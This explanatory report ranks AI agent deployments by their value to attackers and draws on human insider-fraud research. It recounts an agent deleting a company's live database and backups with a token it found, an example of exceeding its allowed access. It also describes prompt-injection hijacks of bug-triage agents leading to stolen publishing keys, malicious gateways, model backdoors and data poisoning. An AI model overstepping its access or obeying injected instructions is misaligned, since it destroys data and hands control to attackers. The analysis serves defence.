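A thief would mainly use an HR system to reach finance or identity systems. They could divert salaries through payroll, or invent an employee to get the accounts that come with the job. An agent that can edit employees' bank details should therefore rank with agents that edit supplier records, and an agent whose records trigger account creation should rank with identity systems. Rating either as an administrative assistant would understate its value to an attacker.

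HR data has some value in itself, especially to a spy. An agent that can read every personnel file but change nothing could reveal who is in debt, who is ill and who has just asked for a raise, though it would be of little use to someone trying to steal a salary.

A recruiting agent that only scores CVs ranks much lower, even though any applicant can send it text, because an attacker who fools it usually gains only an interview. It becomes a much more valuable target if the company also lets it read other applicants' files and send email, or if its notes go to a second agent that creates personnel records. A hidden line in a CV could then start a process that ends in a working login. Requiring a person to create the record from the signed contract, rather than from the agent's notes, would prevent this.

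## What can an attacker gain from an AI system that runs software or physical infrastructure?

An attacker who hijacks an agent that runs software or physical infrastructure can control what other people's computers do, while a hijacked payment or HR agent can give them money, personal data or a login. Depending on the agent, those computers may be the laptops of everyone who uses a program, the servers a company rents from a cloud provider, the controllers in a water plant, or the machines an AI developer uses to train new models.

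### From a bug report to other people's computers

Public software projects usually accept bug reports from anyone, and some now use a coding agent to sort them. A separate automatic job builds each new version of the program and uploads it to a public registry, using an access token known as a publishing key. Users' computers then download the new version, often automatically. If a stranger's bug report can make the agent run a command, and the agent can affect the publishing job, the stranger can get code onto every computer that installs the next version.

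On 21 December 2025 the makers of Cline, an open-source AI coding tool, added an agent built on Anthropic's Claude to sort their bug reports. The security researcher Adnan Khan found a flaw in this setup, which he describes in *Clinejection* (2026). Anyone with a GitHub account could start the agent by opening a bug report, and the agent could run commands as well as read text.

The only secret the agent could reach directly was the key used to pay for its use of Claude. But it shared temporary storage with the job that published Cline's nightly test version. An attacker could plant a file there that would run inside that job and copy its publishing keys, which also worked for Cline's main releases. A review of the agent's own permissions would have found little to worry about, because the risk came from the shared storage.

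Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026, got no useful reply after several attempts, and published it on 9 February. Cline removed the agent that day and began replacing its keys, but deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the key that still worked to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line program. It stayed up for about eight hours and was downloaded about 4,000 times, according to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026). The altered version installed OpenClaw, another AI agent, without asking the user. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* records Cline's statement that OpenClaw was not malicious and that it had found no evidence of exposed user data.

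The rogue release is confirmed, and a hijack of the bug-sorting agent probably led to it, but nobody has proved how the intruder got the key. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the shared storage between 31 January and 3 February, and calls the agent the most obvious way in, but does not claim certainty. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the intruder's identity and aims were unclear.

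The harm was small compared with what the same access allowed. Cline had recently celebrated 5 million installs, and developers' computers often hold source code and keys to other systems. A thief could have published a program that collected those keys. Cline said that its production releases needed a maintainer's approval, but an intruder with a working key can skip that step by uploading a version directly. The Hacker News quotes advice to turn off such keys and use "trusted publishing", in which the registry accepts new versions only from the project's own build system. This makes a stolen key useless but offers less protection against an attacker who controls the build system. Khan's advice, which also covers that case, is to let the agent read reports but not run commands, and to keep any job that holds publishing keys from loading files from shared storage.

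Nine months later, researchers found a similar weakness at OpenAI, a much larger company. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) describes how a prompt injection against an agent that labelled bug reports led to control over the publishing of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which has millions of downloads a month. The attack was a demonstration by researchers at Depi, which sells software for finding such paths, and OpenAI allowed them to disclose it. Depi's customers had seen the warning about Codex and assumed it was a false alarm.

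Attackers can also tamper with the coding agent before the developer installs it. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) reports that on 29 October 2026 a backdoored copy of the extension for Claude Code sat in the code editor Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. Anthropic's own channels were unaffected. The same article describes an instruction file, found in a Downloads folder, that tried to get Codex to install a malicious package. States, as well as thieves, may want this kind of access. In *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that Amazon has linked a North Korean group to poisoned software packages and sees attackers starting to probe AI-based code systems.

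An agent of this kind is highly exposed to attackers and can affect many systems, a combination few roles in finance or HR share. Opening a bug report is free, so an attacker can try many times, and one success can give access to thousands of computers at once.

### Agents that patch, configure and delete

A cloud operations agent maintains the computers a company already runs. It may install updates, change network settings, or create and delete servers by sending commands to a cloud provider. An agent that can install updates on every machine can usually install any other software on them too. An extortionist could use that access to lock the company's files, and a spy could use it to leave a hidden way back in.

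In the six agencies' patching scenario, described earlier, an insider gets the firewall logs erased just by adding that instruction to a patch request. Firewall logs record connections into and out of the network, so without them investigators may be unable to tell what an intruder took or which machines the intruder entered. The insider gains time as well as access, and the extra time makes the next step of the attack more likely to succeed.

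The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend running agents in an environment where they cannot write to logs, and holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. The first measure is stronger because it works even when the person is careless. They also advise grading each action by its impact, its likelihood and whether anyone can reverse it, and requiring human approval for actions such as system resets and the deletion of critical records. Each action needs separate approval, because a manager who sees only a request to patch all machines, with some tidying up at the end, will probably approve it even if the tidying up includes deleting logs.

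Two accidents give an idea of how much damage an agent's permissions can allow. Neither involved an attacker.

The first accident happened on 24 April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for car rental companies. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* reports that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine job in a test environment when it deleted the company's live database and the backups stored beside it. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway, the cloud provider, explains that the agent had found a long-lived token on disk. Railway's website gave customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the agent's command took effect at once. Railway later recovered the data and extended the 48-hour delay to commands sent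 by software.

An attacker could have used prompt injection to lead the same agent to the same token, and a saboteur would have attacked other databases too if the token gave access to them. The new delay makes this access much less valuable to a saboteur, unless the token can also be used to cancel the delay. It doesn't protect against a spy, who would copy the database and leave it intact.

The second accident is disputed. The Decoder cites a Financial Times report that an AI coding tool at Amazon's cloud business caused a 13-hour outage in December 2025 after choosing to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the interruption affected one cost-tracking service in one of its 39 regions and drew no customer inquiries. It adds that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual action. That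 may well be right, but an attacker who had hijacked the tool would have had the same misconfigured access and would have looked for a more important target.

Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Cyera sells data security software, so it has a reason to count generously. Such lists help identify dangerous permissions, but they are weak evidence of which ones attackers will target.

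### Power, water and other physical systems

Operational technology (OT) means programmable equipment that monitors or controls something physical, such as a pump, a generator or a set of traffic lights. An attacker who hijacks this equipment could injure people. On 3 December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries jointly published voluntary advice in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025).

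The principles distinguish small predictive models, which are trained on sensor readings and already run close to the equipment, from large language models, which are typically used in the business offices on data exported from the plant. The table shows how much the principles would allow AI to do.

| What the AI does | What the principles recommend |
|---|---|
| Spots early signs of a fault or predicts when a machine will need maintenance | Acceptable, with staff monitoring its accuracy |
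| Recommends an action to an operator | Acceptable, if the recommendation goes through the plant's normal process for approving changes |
| Adjusts equipment directly | Limit this unless a person is involved, and add safety thresholds or independent sensors that prompt someone to step in |
| Makes safety decisions | Large language models "almost certainly should not" do this |

Every process that uses AI needs a fallback to conventional automation or manual control. The owner should decide in advance how poor the AI's output has to get before the plant switches over. A manual fallback works only if the staff can still run the plant by hand, and CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI may lose that skill. If they have, an attacker who disables the AI could cause more disruption than you would expect from the AI's modest duties.

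The most useful recommendation against hijacking is the network design CISA prefers, in which the plant sends data out to the AI and the AI has no standing connection back in. A maintenance agent that receives last night's pump readings on a separate network can't open a valve, even if an attacker fully controls it. It could still give false advice, and an operator might then shut down a healthy generator or ignore a failing one. The principles therefore suggest checking the AI's output against other evidence, such as vibration, temperature or voltage.

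A read-only agent may also be worth hijacking for the information it can read. CISA says that network diagrams, equipment inventories and safety documents have lasting value to attackers. A saboteur could use them to plan an attack that doesn't go through the AI.

Owners may not always know what AI they have, because some suppliers now build it into their devices. Some of these devices need an internet connection to work. CISA advises buyers to demand details of any built-in AI, ask whether the device can run without a constant connection, and keep the ability to turn off the AI features.

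None of the hijacks described in the earlier sections reached physical equipment, and the principles do not describe such an attack either. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because the principles are a guide to good practice, not a record of incidents. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Publish Guidance on the Principles for the Secure Integration* (2025), a note for water utilities, warns that attackers are increasingly targeting industrial control systems, but it does not say that they are doing so through AI.

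### The systems that build AI models

An AI developer can give agents jobs that hardly exist elsewhere, such as preparing training data, starting training runs and writing the tests that a new model must pass. An attacker who controls one of these agents might use it to steal or change a model.

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, stored as files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's monitoring or safety filters and can train it further to remove its refusals, and the developer can't take the copy back. An agent that can both read the weights and send data out of the network would therefore be an extremely valuable target for a state or a rival company, while one that can start a training run but can't open the files it produces would be worth much less. The files for a leading model are very large, so a strict limit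 on outgoing data would slow the theft and give the developer more time to notice.

To change a future model, the attacker needs an agent that can write to the training data or code. They could then try to plant a backdoor, and perhaps weaken the tests that might reveal it. If the backdoor survived, it would be present wherever customers used the model, such as on help desks and in payment queues, including in deployments set up after the attack. But this plan is slow and could easily fail, because the backdoor has to survive the rest of the training and the attacker may wait months to find out whether it did.

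No attacker in the cases described so far used a hijacked agent to reach weights or training data. Worty and Madder's demonstration concerned the Codex program that people install, not the model behind it. But engineers at AI developers presumably use coding agents too, so a backdoored release could end up on a computer with access to training systems.

### Should the rarest disasters come first?

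A company with limited time must decide whether to start with the AI deployments that attackers are known to have used or with those where a hijack would be catastrophic. The definition of risk CISA uses combines an event's probability with the size of its consequences, so a very unlikely event can rank first if its consequences are large enough.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a utility runs two AI agents. The first answers customers' emails and has a 10% chance each year of a hijack that costs $200,000, an expected loss of $20,000 a year. The second can adjust the equipment at a treatment plant and has a 0.1% chance each year of a hijack that costs $500 million, an expected loss of $500,000 a year. The plant agent's expected loss is 25 times as large, and it would remain the larger of the two unless the plant agent's yearly chance of a hijack fell below one in 25,000.

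A clean record can't show that the probability is that low. If 200 similar plant agents ran for a year without a hijack, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5% a year, since at that rate there is about a 5% chance of seeing no hijacks. Ruling out a rate of one in 25,000 with the same confidence would take about 75,000 agent-years without a hijack, assuming that nobody had missed one. The record is an even poorer guide to saboteurs because of the bias towards profit-seeking attackers that Nagaraj and Lee described.

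The company's estimate of its expected losses may also be too low. If someone steals an AI developer's weights and uses the model for crime, most of the harm falls on people outside the company. A ranking based on the developer's own losses would therefore understate the need to protect the weights.

One argument for ranking targets by observed attacks is that the risk estimates are unreliable. Nobody knows whether the chance of a hijack at the treatment plant is one in a thousand or one in a million, so the expected loss could be $500,000 or $500, and the ranking depends on who makes the guess. An analyst can imagine a disaster for almost any agent, and a company that accepts every such story will neglect the attacks that are already happening. Many agents that could cause a catastrophe also offer little to an ordinary thief. Poisoning a town's water makes no money, and although an extortionist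 might threaten to do it, demanding a ransom for locked files is much less risky.

Observed attacks also show how intruders get in. Cline's agent only sorted bug reports, so a list of the company's most dangerous systems would probably have started with the publishing job instead. Khan notes that security researchers had already publicly described the type of mistake Cline made. A team that followed known attacks and demonstrations could have fixed it with little effort, without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

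The argument for putting catastrophic positions first is stronger where the harm is irreversible, because a company can't wait for the first attack and then adjust. It depends on what the position can do, not on the industry it belongs to. An agent that can change the chemical dosing at a water company belongs near the top even if nobody has ever attacked one, but an agent that predicts pump failures from exported data, with no connection back to the plant, does not belong there merely because it works for the same company. Records of attacks are more useful for deciding which paths to the dosing agent the company should close first, and those paths may begin in a shared folder or an inbox.

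Agents that can influence releases of widely used software rank near the top by either method. In one case, attackers probably got in through a hijacked agent, and their unauthorised release reached users. A more harmful release could have affected far more people. For power and water systems and for model weights, the ranking is still based mostly on judgements about the consequences of an attack.

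## Is a shared supplier a better target than any single deployment?

Most companies that run AI agents rely on other firms for the software, the tools or the model. When a supplier holds access tokens for hundreds of customers, an attacker who breaks in once may be able to enter all of their accounts. Nagaraj and Lee predict that a supplier becomes the best target once it has enough customers. The number required depends on how much an attacker can collect before somebody notices and how much access each customer has granted.

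### The theft of Drift's tokens

Drift is a sales chatbot that companies put on their websites. They can connect it to their Salesforce accounts, where they keep sales records and support requests. Each connection uses an OAuth token.

According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, a page of security notices from Drift's owner, the attacker first got into Salesloft's GitHub account between March and June 2025 and downloaded code. The attacker then entered Drift's cloud systems and took customers' tokens. Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in Google's report on the case, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, that the attacker used the tokens to copy data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* gives Google's count of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.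 The attacker had written a program to automate the theft from each one.

The attacker did not need to interact with the chatbot, so training it to resist prompt injection would have made no difference. An ordinary sales tool with the same tokens would have been just as valuable a target.

Larsen and colleagues think the attacker mainly wanted credentials. After copying the data, the attacker searched it for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud service and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. Customers sometimes paste such secrets into support requests. Cloudflare (2025), an internet infrastructure company that used Drift, found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all. It saw no sign of misuse.

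Gainsight, one of the victims of the Drift thefts, soon became a source of further thefts. It sells software for managing customer relationships that, like Drift, connects to Salesforce. In autumn 2025 attackers stole Gainsight's tokens. SiliconANGLE's *Gainsight breach compromises major tech firms’ Salesforce instances* (2025) reports that Google knew of more than 200 potentially affected Salesforce accounts. An executive quoted in Security Boulevard's *Salesforce* (2025) describes the two breaches as a single chain. That is plausible, but the fact that Gainsight was a Drift victim doesn't prove that the first theft made the second possible.

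### One employee's grant at Vercel

Vercel hosts other companies' websites and applications. In April 2026 it disclosed an intrusion that began at Context.ai, a much smaller company whose AI Office Suite used agents to build presentations and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications.

According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), at least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions. Vercel was not a customer, but its settings appear to have let an employee grant them. Context.ai found an intruder in its cloud systems in March, hired investigators and shut the product down. It learned only in April, partly from Vercel, that the intruder had probably also taken users' tokens.

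According to Vercel's own bulletin (2026), the attacker then took over the employee's Google account, used it to enter the employee's Vercel account, and read some customers' environment variables. These are settings that a program loads when it runs, and they often include database passwords or keys for payment services. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive" to stop anyone from reading it back, and the attacker got only unmarked ones. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) notes that variables were unmarked by default and estimates that a single project commonly has 10 to 30 variables.

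The confirmed damage was limited. Vercel says the attacker reached a small share of its customers and did not tamper with the software packages it publishes. Tampering with those packages would have exposed many more people. Help Net Security's *Vercel breached via compromised third-party AI tool* reports that someone offered the stolen data for sale, claiming it could enable "the largest supply chain attack ever". The seller used the name of a well-known criminal group, which denied involvement.

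Vercel's customers had no relationship with Context.ai, so they could hardly have anticipated this. Vercel's own list of suppliers might not have included it either. But a permission graph would show a path from Context.ai through the employee to Vercel's internal systems, and from there to the customers' databases. The attacker may not have known about this path at first. Vercel says the compromise of Context.ai could have affected hundreds of users at many organisations, so the attacker could have taken all the tokens and then looked for the most useful one.

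### What are 700 customers worth?

Suppose a supplier has 700 customers, and the data or access it holds for each is worth $5,000 to an attacker. One intrusion is then worth up to 700 × $5,000 = $3.5 million. An attacker will rarely collect all of it, so the table applies two invented discounts.

| Assumption | Customers who yield something | Gain from one intrusion |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker robs every customer | 700 | $3.5 million |
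| The supplier cancels the tokens when the attacker has robbed 40% of them | 280 | $1.4 million |
| Half of those customers had granted too little access to be worth anything | 140 | $700,000 |

An attacker who hijacks the hypothetical help-desk agent from earlier has a 30% chance at $2 million, which is worth $600,000 on average. After the discounts, the supplier is worth only slightly more than the agent. Each of its customers now adds $1,000, so with fewer than 600 customers it would be worth less. If the supplier were also five times harder to break into, it would need 3,000 customers to match the agent.

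A supplier can therefore be a far better target than any of its ordinary customers and still a worse one than a single exceptionally powerful agent. But an attacker who breaks into a help-desk supplier could get many such agents at once.

A case from June 2026 suggests that fast discovery limits the damage. Klue sells an AI product for studying competitors and has about 500 customers, according to Martin, a journalist who covers Salesforce. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary* (2026) reports that an intruder added code to its integration service on 11 June and collected customers' tokens. Salesforce noticed suspicious activity and warned Klue on 12 June, and Klue replaced the tokens that morning. FINRA, which oversees US brokerage firms, counts more than a dozen organisations that confirmed they were affected in its *Cybersecurity Alert* (2026). The gap between this and Drift's 700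 is probably smaller than it looks, because Google counted organisations that might have lost data, whereas FINRA counted only confirmed cases.

Even a warning within a day can come too late for a particular customer. The attacker who compromised Drift spent several days studying Cloudflare's Salesforce account, then copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Salesloft cancelled the tokens three days later, and Cloudflare learned that it was a victim three days after that.

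Customers can also make a stolen token less useful. Okta used both Drift and Gainsight and lost nothing in either case, according to its *First Drift, now Gainsight* (2025). It had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's own internet addresses, so the attackers' attempts from elsewhere failed. Okta sells security products, but this protection came from a setting that Salesforce already offers. CyberScoop reports that many companies don't use it because the work is manual and requires information from every supplier. The restriction would fail if an attacker sent requests from inside the supplier's own systems, as Klue's intruder might have done.

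The calculation also leaves out the work of turning stolen data into money. Copying records from 700 accounts is easy to automate, but the Klue attackers then had to extort their victims. If extortion cost $2,000 per customer, the 140 valuable customers would yield $420,000 instead of $700,000, and the help-desk agent would again be the better target. Cheap AI labour should reduce this cost, which would make suppliers with many small customers more attractive.

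### Tool servers

Some tool servers run on the supplier's computers and hold tokens for many customers, much as Drift did. Others run on each customer's machine, but the supplier can still change the software, so an attacker who takes over the publisher's account can send a malicious update to everyone who installs new versions automatically. Since a handful of servers account for most downloads, a few publishers have an unusually large reach.

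Attackers can also publish their own malicious entries in the public registries where developers share written skills for agents. The survey *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites a report by the security company Koi Research on 341 malicious skills aimed at users of OpenClaw, the agent that the unauthorised Cline release installed. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which a single malicious entry in a shared registry could spread to every deployment that installed skills automatically.

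The usual check on downloaded software compares a file's digital fingerprint with the published one to make sure nobody altered it on the way. It doesn't catch a harmful instruction that was in the skill from the start, because the fingerprints still match. To find one, someone has to read the text and consider what an agent would do with it.

### Gateways that hold many keys

A gateway, also called a router, passes an agent's requests to one of several model providers. It simplifies billing and lets a company change models without rewriting its software. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the gateway keeps the providers' keys and gives each user a single key. It also has access to the prompts, tool results and any passwords they contain.

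Stolen model keys would mainly give a thief free computing, but control of the gateway would let them hijack every agent that uses it. Suppose the wholesaler's model correctly asks to pay €4,200 to the packaging supplier. A malicious gateway could replace the account number before the request reaches the wholesaler's software, which would then pay the thief. Even a perfect score on prompt injection tests would not have protected the company, because the model's request was correct. The software could still refuse the payment if it checked the account number against a list that the gateway can't change.

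Some gateways already behave maliciously. *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) cites a study of 428 routers by Liu and others, in which nine (about 2%) inserted malicious tool calls and 18 (about 4%) abused credentials that passed through them. These were commodity services run by third parties, so the rates are weak evidence about gateways that companies run themselves. The rates may also be too low, because a router can wait for a particular keyword or number of requests before it misbehaves, and two routers in the study did adapt to avoid detection.

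Running your own gateway removes the risk of an untrustworthy operator but not the risk from the gateway's software. LiteLLM is a widely used gateway program. On 24 March 2026, someone uploaded two malicious versions of it to PyPI, the main public registry for Python software, where they stayed for about 40 minutes. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the added code appears to have searched for cloud keys, database passwords and other secrets and sent them to the attacker. LiteLLM's developers believe the attack began with a compromised security scanner that they used while building releases.

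Customers who ran LiteLLM's official packaged version were safe because it kept its components at set versions and didn't install the new uploads. Some other companies could have installed the malicious code without choosing LiteLLM, since agent frameworks and tool servers sometimes include LiteLLM as a component.

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* proposes running gateways inside sealed hardware, so that even the operator can't read or change the traffic. Customers could verify which program was running there. This should work well against a dishonest operator, but customers would still need to know that the program was safe.

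### One model in many deployments

Every deployment of a model uses the same weights. If a certain wording makes the model ignore its instructions, an attacker can try that wording on a help desk, an invoice agent and a coding agent at three companies. All three deployments share the flaw, though each company's safeguards may still stop the attack.

A backdoor would be more reliable because the attacker would already know the trigger. Suppose someone trained a model to approve any invoice containing a particular odd phrase. The phrase would work at the wholesaler and at every other company whose invoice agent used that model. The same backdoor would be useless to the attacker in a chatbot that only answers questions about opening hours, because a backdoor can't use permissions that the agent doesn't have.

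Planting a backdoor may take little data. In a 2025 experiment by Souly, Rando and others, which *Malice in Agentland* (2025) cites, about 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. The attacker apparently needs a roughly fixed number of documents rather than a fixed share of the training data. Researchers had expected the largest model to need far more, because it had trained on more than 20 times as much data as the smallest. However, the backdoor in the main experiment only made the model produce gibberish, and leading commercial models are much larger than those tested. An outsider would also have to get the documents past the developer's filters.

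*Malice in Agentland* tested a more dangerous behaviour, in which agents leaked confidential information when they met a trigger. Poisoning 2% of the recorded tasks used to train an agent was enough to make the leak succeed over 80% of the time. When the researchers further trained a model that already had a backdoor on clean data, the backdoor survived. A company that downloads a free model and adapts it to its own work therefore can't assume that its training will remove an existing backdoor. The 2026 survey of threats to agents also warns that models on public sharing sites can contain hidden triggers.

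These experiments show that poisoning is technically possible, but they don't show that anyone has done it to a major commercial model. For a thief, stealing tokens is quicker and much more predictable. A more patient state might prefer poisoning, especially if one model came to run many of another country's payment systems and help desks.

Relying on one model also weakens checks inside a company. If the same model handles invoices and approves payments, a backdoor trigger in a contract could affect both steps. Using a second developer's model for approvals should help, although the two models could share a weakness if their developers trained them on the same poisoned web pages. Rules in ordinary software, such as a limit on who can receive money, don't depend on either model. If someone discovers a backdoor in a company's only model, the company may also have to stop all its agents until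 it has tested a replacement.

### Do large suppliers defend themselves better?

Many companies would be less safe without shared suppliers. A wholesaler with two IT staff can't watch for intruders around the clock or test a model against thousands of attacks, but a large supplier can spread the cost of doing both over all its customers. In the Klue case, Salesforce noticed the suspicious activity and raised the alarm. Google and Salesloft say the Drift thefts came through the connected app, and Google adds that they did not involve a flaw in Salesforce's core platform.

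Suppose, with invented figures, that 700 companies would each have a 2% chance of a break-in every year if they ran their own systems, and that a supplier they all shared would have a 1% chance. Each company would halve its risk by using the supplier, and the average number of victims would fall from 14 a year to seven. But a break-in at the supplier would hit all 700 companies at once, about once a century. Each company should be happy with the lower risk, but an insurer or a government might not be, because it would have to cope with all the victims in the same week.

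The supplier's 1% is also unlikely to stay fixed. A supplier that is five times harder to break into but attracts 20 times as many attempts will suffer more break-ins. Its defences have to improve as it becomes more valuable to attackers.

In the cases above, the attackers got in through companies that had access to the large platforms, not through flaws in the platforms. Context.ai's tool had only hundreds of users, by Vercel's account, but a break-in there still gave attackers a way into Vercel. Large suppliers can be vulnerable too, as Gainsight was, even though its owner reportedly paid $1.1 billion for it in 2020. The most attractive supplier is probably one with many customers, broad permissions and weaker security than the systems it connects to. To find such suppliers, a company should check the tokens it has issued, including those its employees granted on their own, because a list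 of contracts would have missed Context.ai.

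## What does research on human insiders say about positions of trust?

Researchers have studied many cases in which companies trusted the wrong people with money and systems. An insider is someone who has, or used to have, authorised access to an organisation's systems. A malicious insider resembles a hijacked AI agent because both can misuse permissions that the organisation granted. Records of insider crime can therefore help identify the positions that allow the most harm, though some findings depend on human motives that an agent lacks.

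### Different crimes come from different posts

CERT, a security programme at Carnegie Mellon University, has studied insiders since 2001. Its researchers distinguish sabotage, fraud and theft of intellectual property, such as source code or engineering drawings. The institute that runs CERT counted 248 frauds, 134 acts of sabotage and 84 thefts of intellectual property among US cases (SEI, 2011).

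Saboteurs mostly come from technical jobs. *Insider Threat Study* (Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues, 2005) examined 49 incidents from 1996 to 2002. Technical staff were responsible for 86% of them, and system administrators alone for 38%. About 90% of the saboteurs had received administrator or other privileged access when hired.

An administrator at a defence manufacturer was angry that his role had shrunk. He moved the software that ran the company's manufacturing onto a single server and intimidated a colleague into giving him the only backup tapes. After the company fired him, a program he had planted deleted the last copy. The company estimated the damage at more than $10 million and laid off about 80 people. This is a human example of permission concentration, much of which the administrator arranged himself.

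Fraud seldom requires technical skill. *Insider Threat Study* (Cummings, Lewellen and colleagues, 2012) examined 67 insider frauds, mostly at US financial firms. Very few perpetrators had technical jobs, and more than half used access that their employer had given them at some point. Managers caused an average of $200,105 in damage over 33 months, compared with $112,188 over 18 months for other staff. But accountants who were not managers caused an average of $472,096 and went undetected for 41 months. Access to the accounts apparently mattered more than rank, although one or two large thefts can distort averages from groups this small.

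People who steal intellectual property tend to be current employees who work with it, including engineers, programmers and salespeople. Their methods can be simple. The *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) lists email as the most common way of taking data out of an organisation, with 141 incidents, followed by removable media with 90 and paper with 80.

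These crimes correspond roughly to the aims of thieves, saboteurs and spies. A company that studied only fraud would worry about its accountants and might overlook the system administrators who could sabotage it.

### Losses by seniority and department

The largest current collection of fraud cases is *Occupational Fraud 2026*, published by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators. It covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, with a median loss of $104,000. Employees and managers each committed 41% of the frauds, but the median loss was $50,000 for employees and $125,000 for managers. Owners and executives committed 16%, and the median loss from their frauds was $475,000.

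Frauds by owners and executives also went undetected for longer, with a median of 23 months compared with 8 months for employees. Dividing the median loss by the median duration gives about $21,000 a month for owners and executives and $6,000 for employees. This crude calculation suggests that authority lets people steal faster as well as for longer.

The table shows losses for some of the departments in the same survey.

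| Department | Cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Executive and upper management | 198 | $345,000 |
| Board of directors | 30 | $316,000 |
| Finance | 120 | $200,000 |
| Accounting | 261 | $164,000 |
| Information technology | 74 | $150,000 |
| Purchasing | 118 | $120,000 |
| Human resources | 36 | $68,000 |
| Customer service | 214 | $50,000 |

This table is a poor basis for ranking AI agents because ACFE counts only frauds in which people enrich themselves by misusing their employer's resources. Its figures therefore understate the value of gatekeeping authority to an attacker. A help-desk clerk who can reset passwords may have little to steal personally, but Clorox, in its lawsuit, blames a very costly attack on this kind of clerk. The figures also leave out sabotage, which is why the IT department ranks below accounting.

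### What the case collections leave out

These collections include only insiders who were caught. ACFE accepted only completed investigations in which the examiner was reasonably sure who committed the fraud, and 2,402 of the 10,276 responses were usable. It asked each examiner to describe the largest fraud they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, so the typical fraud is probably smaller than $104,000. But the survey cannot include a fraud that someone hid successfully, and senior staff may be better placed to hide one.

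CERT's cases have a different bias, toward insiders who were prosecuted. Nearly all the cases that Cummings and colleagues studied ended in a criminal conviction, but companies often avoid prosecution because it is expensive, difficult or embarrassing. Keeney and colleagues also warn that their known cases may not represent the unknown ones.

None of these studies has a comparison group of honest staff in the same posts. Accountants committed 13% of the frauds in ACFE's survey, but without knowing how many accountants the organisations employed, we can't tell whether an accountant is more likely to steal than a salesperson. The data are much better evidence of how much harm someone in a post can do than of how often people in that post do it. This matters less for AI agents, because we have to estimate the chance of a hijack from tests of agents anyway.

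### How governments grade a post

Governments often grade a post before they choose someone to fill it. In the United States, the Office of Personnel Management provides a standard tool for this, the *Position Designation Tool*. According to the tool, federal rules require agency heads to grade every covered post as high, moderate or low risk, based on how much harm its holder could do to the efficiency or integrity of the service. National security posts also receive a sensitivity level.

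The hiring manager completes the assessment and the human resources office validates it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Position Sensitivity* page. The answers determine the type and depth of a candidate's background investigation, according to *Position Designation System (PDS) and Position Designation Tool (PDT)* from DCSA, the defence agency that carries out most of these investigations.

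An undated form, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Position Designation Decision Form*, shows how such a grade can be calculated. The assessor gives the post points on five factors:

- the degree of public trust
- responsibility for money or other assets
- importance to the programme
- level of authority within the programme
- the supervision that the post receives

The total score gives a provisional risk level and a minimum investigation, which the assessor can adjust for unusual features of the post. A payroll clerk, for example, would score points for handling money, and presumably more if nobody reviewed the clerk's work. Weak supervision adds to the risk, so a company could make the same post less risky by checking the work more often.

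Britain's National Protective Security Authority, which advises organisations on physical and personnel security, recommends a role-based assessment that starts from assets instead of duties. An organisation first identifies what it most needs to protect and which roles have access to it. It then considers what harm someone in each role could do with that access, how likely that harm is and whether existing measures would prevent it. If they wouldn't, the organisation can vet candidates for the role more thoroughly, restrict its access or supervise the people in it more closely.

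Vetting alone would have missed most of the fraudsters in ACFE's survey. Employers had run background checks on 64% of them, and 88% of those checks found nothing worrying. Vetting may have kept out other people who would have stolen, but these results mean that a post with dangerous permissions still needs supervision after a trustworthy candidate has filled it.

### Does separation of duties limit fraud?

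At the wholesaler, separation of duties could mean that one clerk adds suppliers and another approves payments. A dishonest clerk who invents a supplier would then have to deceive or recruit the second clerk, and a failed attempt could expose the fraud.

Separation of duties is standard advice, and Gardner and colleagues include it among their 22 best practices. Direct evidence that it works is harder to find. ACFE compared losses with and without 18 controls, but separation of duties was not one of them.

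Small organisations offer an indirect test because they often have too few staff to divide the work. ACFE reports how common several types of fraud were among the cases at smaller and larger organisations.

| Type of fraud | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more employees |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | 28% | 18% |
| Cheque and payment tampering | 18% | 8% |
| Payroll | 13% | 8% |
| Corruption | 40% | 42% |

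Separation of duties should make billing, payment and payroll fraud harder, and all three were more common in cases from small organisations than in cases from larger ones. Corruption, such as taking a bribe from a supplier, usually involves a second person already, and it was about equally common in both groups. You would expect this pattern if separation of duties worked, but small organisations also lack other protections. Only 41% had regular management review, compared with 79% of larger ones.

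The median loss also rose with the number of people involved, from $55,000 when one person acted alone to $125,000 when two colluded and $324,000 when three or more did. ACFE suggests that accomplices can get past controls that would stop one person. Larger opportunities may also attract more people, or need more people to exploit them.

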